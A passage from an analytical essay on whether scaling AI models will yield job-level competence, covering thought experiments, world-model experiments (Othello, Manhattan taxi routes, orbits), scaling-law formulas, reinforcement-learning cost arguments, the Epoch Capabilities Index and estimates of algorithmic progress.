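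Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But a machine has to exist to do work, and the arithmetic rules out building one that relies on pure storage. The machine would also have no information about events after the programmers finished. Block accepts this, since a castaway with no news for 25 years can still be intelligent, but it would be a serious fault in an office worker.

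LLMs handle far longer exchanges with roughly 10¹² parameters, so by the same arithmetic they cannot have stored a reply to each one. They must use the same parameters for enormous numbers of different conversations, which works only if training has picked up regularities that those conversations share. These may not be the regularities a person would use, and they may not hold everywhere.

The philosopher John Searle had published a similar thought experiment in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with an English rule book while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside find the answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols only by their form, so he concludes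 that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. A common reply is that Searle is only one component, and the whole system of person, rules and notes does understand. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still understand no Chinese.

Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are good, so they stay the same whoever is right. A firm could use the room to answer letters in Chinese. Understanding would matter to customers only when they pay partly to be understood, as some psychotherapy patients may. The story does not support Premise 1 either, since Searle assumes that somebody could write a good enough rule book.

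### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) gives a more developed version of Hofstadter's comparison with an aeroplane that does not flap its wings. It compares today's arguments about the brain with those a sceptic about flying machines could have made in the late 1800s. Birds flap their wings, soar long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody then knew how to make a machine do these things. Kokotajlo guessed that the real obstacle was the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. On this reading, the Wright brothers' ingenuity did not determine the decade in which powered flight arrived, though it helped to decide who flew first.

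Extra power helps because it makes a workable design easier to find, but it does not make every design work. Kokotajlo notes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times as powerful. He expects extra power to help neural networks in the same way, since more parameters and longer training should let cruder designs succeed.

Kokotajlo also explains why the brain would look intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could do as much. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to kill the child. Evolution had to economise in ways that engineers do not. So a critic who names something that brains have and machines lack must also show that the machine needs it and that engineers will not soon find a way to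 supply it.

That demand is fair, but the comparison with flight establishes little else. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about when AI will match people, including for forecasts that use brain size as a benchmark. He would like to know whether other inventions with natural counterparts followed the same course.

Flight is also an easy case because it has one simple measure of success. A machine can fly if it stays up under its own power and goes where the pilot steers it, and it doesn't need a bird's other abilities. Work has many measures of success; an accountant, for example, has to get the figures right, notice when a client's story doesn't fit them, explain the result and know when to ask for help. Failing badly at one of these can make the rest worthless. Jobs also developed around human abilities. Marblestone suggested to Transformer that people may be better at learning what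 matters in a human world, such as how to read faces and make social decisions, rather than at learning in general. Many jobs depend on these skills, so leaving out a feature of the brain is more likely to matter for work than leaving out a feature of birds was for flight.

Birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings. Designers could leave out feathers, but they still needed a way to produce lift. Some part of how people do a task may be just as unavoidable, such as keeping track of the situation the task is about.

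### What happens outside the tested cases

Suppose one pupil has memorised every sum up to 100 + 100 and another has learned to carry. They get the same marks in a test of small sums, but only the second can add 347 and 285. The best practical reason to care about process is that it determines what a system will do in cases nobody has tested.

A high score can also mean less than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Players may choose any column that has space. A program that picks columns at random, and keeps no record of the discs, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

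Researchers have therefore looked for a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces the data. Two early experiments have shaped the debate. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but their settings were simple enough that researchers could compare what a network had learned with the truth.

### The Othello experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, with an arbitrary label for each square, and no rules or information about the board or the colours.

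After training on 20 million random games, the network's top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for another copy whose training data excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so the researchers also changed the internal activity until the probe reported a different state for one square. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12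 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had made no difference. The method worked even on positions that no legal game can reach.

Later studies strengthened the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes work from 2023 in which a much simpler probe succeeded once it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard also trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of the models' next moves were illegal, but the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

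Nobody designed the Othello board into these networks. They came to represent it because doing so helps predict legal moves, so brute-force training can produce at least some of the structure a person would use. The networks still learned in a completely different way from a beginner, who can learn the rules in a few minutes.

### The New York taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues found a much less reassuring case using taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, worked out routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both gave legal directions almost every time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

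The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how often the whole route stayed legal and reached its destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver who knew the streets could recover from any of these detours. Another test compared pairs of routes that reach the same corner and are headed for the same destination. A network with an accurate map should allow the same onward routes after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 50%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and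 flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that near-perfect directions had come from an incoherent map.

That conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined its internal activity and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's internal position to put the taxi at a different corner, the network usually chose the correct turn from there.

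The network erred because it sometimes lost its place on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal, which almost never occurred in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The original conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard.

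Scale could explain some of the difference between the two networks, because the random-walk network was larger and trained on about thirty times as many routes. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network of that larger size on slightly varied shortest routes, with ten times as many examples as the original set, and it coped with detours no better. Variety in the data seems to have mattered more than quantity. The same happened in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced changes of move, while one trained on championship games failed at once. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also reports that more exploratory random walks in the training data improve planning on unfamiliar problems.

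A machine trained only on records of experts doing their jobs smoothly may fail at the first interruption. Like directions that give only the shortest route, these records show little about how to recover from a wrong turn. This matters for the plan to automate jobs by collecting data on them. Reinforcement learning should help, because it also takes the model into the situations that follow a mistake.

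### General procedures or many special cases

A network can make excellent predictions about something with neat rules, such as Othello or a street map, without learning those rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in new solar systems. They then briefly trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravity determines both the orbits and the forces, but the formula implied by the network's answers made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had learned tricks for predicting positions that were of little use for predicting forces.

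In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the network's design. The original version divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it did not learn this well even from 20 billion training tokens. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it began to represent Newtonian forces. These few simple changes worked where a large amount of data had not, although the researchers had an advantage in choosing them because they already knew the right answer.

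Research suggests that LLMs often combine many partial rules. In arithmetic, researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". To add 47 and 35, for example, some units might make answers between 75 and 90 more likely, while others do the same for answers that end in 2. Only 82 fits both rules. Nobody teaches addition this way, but it is not memorisation either, since each rule applies to many different sums.

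These rules can also work across different kinds of question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code, and found that a small shared set of units handled all three. When a model answered correctly in one form but wrongly in another, copying the activity of the shared units from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Like the random-walk network, the models contained what they needed to answer correctly but did not always use it.

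A system that relies on a collection of partial rules is weakest where the rules disagree. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. A person would convert both lengths to the same unit. The models behaved more as if they were weighing two clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, and they made most of their mistakes when the clues conflicted and the quantities were close. In one model's comparisons of lengths that differed by less than about 60%, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in its preferences, while the two clues explained 76%.

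These were fairly small models that answered without writing out their steps, and a model that first wrote out the conversion might well avoid the problem. But a warehouse that tested a model like these with questions such as whether 5 g is more than 2 kg would see almost perfect results and learn nothing about how it compares 950 g with 1 kg.

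## Scaling laws: what more computation buys

A model that combines partial rules can still improve if more training gives it better rules and resolves the conflicts between them. Premise 2 is that more computation will produce such improvements by a predictable amount. The evidence for this is very good for text prediction, which pretraining improves directly. It gets weaker as the tasks measured become more like work someone would pay for.

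### Prediction loss and power laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that follows is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss above zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

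In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also found that the network's depth and width hardly mattered within a wide range. These results strongly support brute-force scaling, although adjusting a transformer's depth and width is a much smaller architectural change than inventing the transformer.

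Kaplan's team also calculated how best to use more computation. They advised developers with ten times as much to use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained several of the largest models of the next two years, which had 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

That was poor advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower on a schedule during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so short runs were measured partway through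 a schedule meant for a long one. This made them look worse than they needed to and distorted the comparison between size and data.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

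### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it measures how unpredictable the text is. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every pattern in the text. The term B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from learning on a limited amount of text in a limited number of steps. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, because each token requires roughly six operations per parameter.

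The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens for each parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had 20. The fitting program had averaged errors that it should have added up, so it stopped before it found the best fit, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made matters worse. With the corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction supported the practical advice:

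L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to Gopher, Chinchilla, and two larger models in which parameters and text grow by the same factor. A tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies each by √10, or about 3.16.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | 10 times the computation | 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
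| Tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unpredictability of text | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 | 0.0493 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 | 1.9211 | 1.8862 |

Using ten times Chinchilla's computation reduces the total loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. This raises the typical probability that the model gives the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The next tenfold increase reduces the loss by only 0.035. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that a better model could still avoid, so each gain is smaller than the last.

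Dividing the increase evenly between parameters and text also lowers the loss. Using the whole first tenfold increase for parameters would give a loss of 1.929, and using it all for text would give 1.931. Developers often depart from this balance on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

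### How far the curve extends

Chinchilla was more than four times the size of the largest model behind the formula, so its success was a fair test of the prediction. But a curve can fit the existing models closely and still leave a lot of doubt about the next ones. The original and corrected constants come from the same experiments, yet they give different estimates of how much of Chinchilla's loss a better model could avoid: 0.23 with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones.

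This kind of disagreement is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in how researchers train and test models and fit the laws can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them. *Skaling* (2026) compares errors inside and outside the range of data used for fitting. The Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large far outside that range as inside it for one large set of models, and about six times as large for another. A proposed replacement nearly halved the errors inside the range for the first set, but hardly reduced them far outside it.

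So a developer can be fairly confident about a model ten times larger than the last, but much less confident about one a thousand times larger, which is the kind of increase Premise 3 depends on.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning and inference. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of the longer chains of reasoning that extra inference computation allows.

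Patel complained in December 2025 that reinforcement learning had no well-fitted public trend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had already supplied part of one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held out 1,000 of the problems for testing, and the model attempted each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. Its score was the share of attempts that succeeded. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by a single AI chip).

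A score cannot exceed 100%, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

(R − R₀) / (A − R₀) = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here *R* is the score after an amount of computation *C*, *R₀* is the score at the start and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, the model has made 9% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A tenfold increase in computation can therefore raise the score a lot near C_mid but very little far above it.

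In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. The prediction extended the fitted range by only a factor of two, whereas pretraining laws have held over many powers of ten.

Different training recipes also had different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular refinements changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that did best with little computation fell behind with more, which the researchers connect with Sutton's bitter lesson. A much larger model surpassed the small model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

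A flattening curve therefore shows the limit of one recipe, one model and one set of problems. A better idea or a bigger network may raise that limit, but the curve can't be used to predict when. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition rose too, and joint training on mathematics and code gave similar curves. But Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many rounds of action, which are closer to office work, for later research.

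### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning had improved models for relatively little computation, but that this was about to end. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. When the model used 100 times as much computation at inference, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need two such increases, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. This roughly matches a later chart, in which scores rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

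Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each new generation used about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier studies had found that 100 times the training improved models about as much as 1,000 times the inference. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many powers of ten as inference, or a million times more, to match that gain, although Ord calls this an educated guess.

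| Gain | Pretraining | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | not estimated | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Sparse feedback is a plausible cause of these poor returns. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same computation.

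Developers could ignore this while they were doing very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of the pretraining compute to 10%, the total cost of training rises by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A millionfold increase from there would take five years of the whole world's electricity. Inference could still grow, but a company pays for it every time somebody uses the model, and a model that needs 30 times as many tokens for a task costs 30 times as much per task.

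Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. If a recipe doubled the slope in Ord's charts, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. But the comparison used much smaller training runs, so it shows only that the rate Ord estimated can change. The larger model that needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning also suggests that the rate can change, since the amount of reinforcement learning needed depends on pretraining.

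Epoch AI also replies that the cost of a given result falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score, which cut the cost to roughly a third. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that prices for real work may fall more slowly, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle.

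This reply is stronger for replacing workers than for scientific discovery, because a firm that wants its invoices checked can wait until a machine costs less than a clerk's wage. But Ord's argument still applies to each new kind of task, which is expensive at first.

### From loss to capability

A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are commas, common words and the ends of phrases. Suppose that only one token in a hundred decides whether an answer is right. If the fall of 0.053 in the worked example came entirely from those tokens, the model's probability of getting them right would rise about 200-fold, say from 0.4% to 80%. But the answers would be no better if the fall came entirely from better guesses about spelling and punctuation.

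Small improvements in accuracy at each step can also produce large improvements on long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. A steady fall in the error rate per step can therefore look like no progress for years before the model suddenly starts to succeed.

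Chinchilla shows that the connection between loss and ability can be real. According to the corrected formula, its loss was only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. That was more than seven percentage points better than Gopher. Nobody could have predicted this gain from the loss curve without first comparing loss and exam scores for other models. Marcus's objection to premise 2 holds to that extent, because the law predicts only loss, and researchers have to measure how loss relates to each other quantity.

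### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are a poor way to follow this relation for long, because models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join them into a single scale. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark one for its difficulty, *D*, and they use a curve that goes smoothly from 0 to 1:

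score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. With α, the steepness, set to 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place all three benchmarks and both models on the same scale. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible results.

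Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch AI says that equal differences should represent equal improvements. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans.

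In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had set records. The record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table gives some of the records and the value of the relevant line at about the same date. Epoch AI reported the last two scores in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November 2026.

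| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The line is based only on records up to June 2026, so the last two rows are a test of it. Epoch AI gave a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for mid-November, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range.

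These results count against part of Ord's forecast. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap reinforcement learning and feared that developers were losing the ability to turn computation into intelligence. A year later, progress had if anything sped up. But the index cannot test Ord's exchange rate, because it tracks performance against time rather than against computation. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and better algorithms also contributed to the rise. The leading companies keep their training curves confidential, so the 10,000-fold figure has not been confirmed or refuted.

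### One factor and its exceptions

The index works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, but it does surprisingly well. The index explained an average of 71% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had used these same scores to fit the index, which makes the fit look better than it would on new scores. The index also explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which they had not used to build it, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

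A common factor in models' benchmark scores need not reflect a general ability within each model. Among children aged three to twelve, the taller ones know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to have more computation, more data and better training than older ones, and developers try to improve them on many benchmarks at once. That alone could explain much of the correlation between scores. Predicting office performance from the common factor requires assuming that office work resembles the benchmarks, or at least that developers will work as hard to improve models at it.

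The exceptions suggest that developers' choices matter. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that, across most generations, Anthropic's models have done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores predict, although the mathematics gap may be closing. The index is also a poor guide to narrow systems, because a highly specialised model can score low despite excelling in its own field.

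OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Its lead was less clear in software. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that it scored seven points higher than its predecessor at coding but only equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It came first on a test of automated business workflows, with 69%, but its long written work was presented less well than its predecessor's.

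Percentages on different tests are not comparable, since one test may be easier. Comparing Astra with other models is more informative, and by that standard it stands out more in mathematics than in software. Its overall progress also depends on which index is used. It scored eight points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, a large gain, while OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models performed similarly on Artificial Analysis's general index. Neither index is a sample of what people do at work.

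A model's score can fall sharply when the same test is rebuilt with newer problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might already have been exposed to these flaws, so it built a version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the announcement. The new flaws may have been harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. But an employer who relied on the first score would have greatly overestimated how well Astra could handle recent flaws.

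The index measures how difficult tasks are for AI, not for people. A task that every clerk finds easy can count as hard if models usually fail it. A rising line therefore shows that models are improving on tests like those in the collection, but not when they reach the human standard for a job.

### Whether the data will run out

Scaling needs text as well as chips. At the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the useful public text written by people totals roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. A run at that ratio would use all of it at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on 100 tokens per parameter would use it all at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

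More parameters can make up for missing text only to a degree. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same data, but by the formula, even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892. A model with 100 times Chinchilla's computation, split evenly between parameters and data, would have a lower loss.

Better use of text helps more. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that developers need fewer tokens per parameter with higher-quality text. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a system that looks up passages during training, which exposes it to about ten times as many tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns. Together, these methods could delay the limit considerably, although none removes it.

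Reinforcement learning changes the problem more deeply, because the model's own attempts become its training data. Khatri and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same roughly 52,000 problems, and it kept learning from its new attempts, at least until it neared its ceiling. Forethought's prediction that data shortages will slow AI without stopping its acceleration is therefore most convincing for subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

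The case for scaling is less convincing for work that leaves no public record and has no automatic check. Suppose a bookkeeper knows which clients will pay late and which will take offence at a reminder. The web contains very little about those clients, and no program can check the bookkeeper's decisions when they are made. To teach a model this, a developer would have to record people doing the work, or let the model try and wait to see who paid.

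## How much of the progress comes from ideas

A scaling law predicts how much a model improves when a developer adds computation and text without changing the method. No leading company keeps the same method for long, so some of the improvement since 2012 must come from better ideas. The size of that share matters for premise 2, because if most of the improvement came from ideas, a developer who only bought more chips would soon fall behind the trend.

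### Measuring an idea in units of computation

Researchers measure an idea by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs only 10²⁰, the gain is 10. In general, the gain *f* satisfies

performance of new method with C / f(C) = performance of old method with C

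where *C* is the computation the old method uses. Writing *f*(*C*) instead of plain *f* allows the gain to be larger for big training runs than for small ones, or the reverse. Multiplying a model's physical computation by the gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain from ideas using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Newer models were usually larger as well as better designed, so the study adds the date to a scaling formula and estimates how much less computation a later model needed for the same loss. By this estimate, the computation needed halved about every eight months. The total gain usually quoted from the study is 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 halvings.

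That total is very uncertain. The researchers gave a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Over the same period, halving every 14 months would produce a gain of about 300-fold, and halving every 5 months a gain of about 9-million-fold. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives an even wider range of 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence. The estimate may also be biased, because the models with the most computation tended to have the best methods too. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the gain about ten times smaller.

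Physical computation grew about 10^7-fold over the same years, while ideas contributed a 22,000-fold gain, or about 10^4.3. Because the two factors multiply, a fair comparison uses their exponents. Computation accounts for 7 of the 11.3 powers of ten, or 62%, and ideas account for the other 38%.

Other estimates of the yearly rate are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month figure with halving times of 6 months, implied by a guess from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 7½ months, implied by a study of falling prices. But we cannot tell from these rates which ideas produced the gain, or whether they would have produced it without bigger computers.

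### Testing the ideas one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern system with its older equivalent and measuring how much more computation the system then needed. They tested, among other things, how the network marks each token's position, how it keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, and which rule the training algorithm uses to adjust the parameters. Most of these refinements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2.

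The gains also overlapped. The researchers compared a small modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of language network before 2017. If the separately measured gains had multiplied, the transformer would have needed 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM. It needed 7.9 times less, perhaps because several of the refinements correct the same weakness.

Some ideas were hard to test on small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies. They allowed a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That gives

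7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with scale

The missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger networks. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its input. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes and measured the avoidable loss, which is the loss beyond the 1.9 they attributed to the unpredictability of the text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

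The fitted curves explain the difference:

Transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

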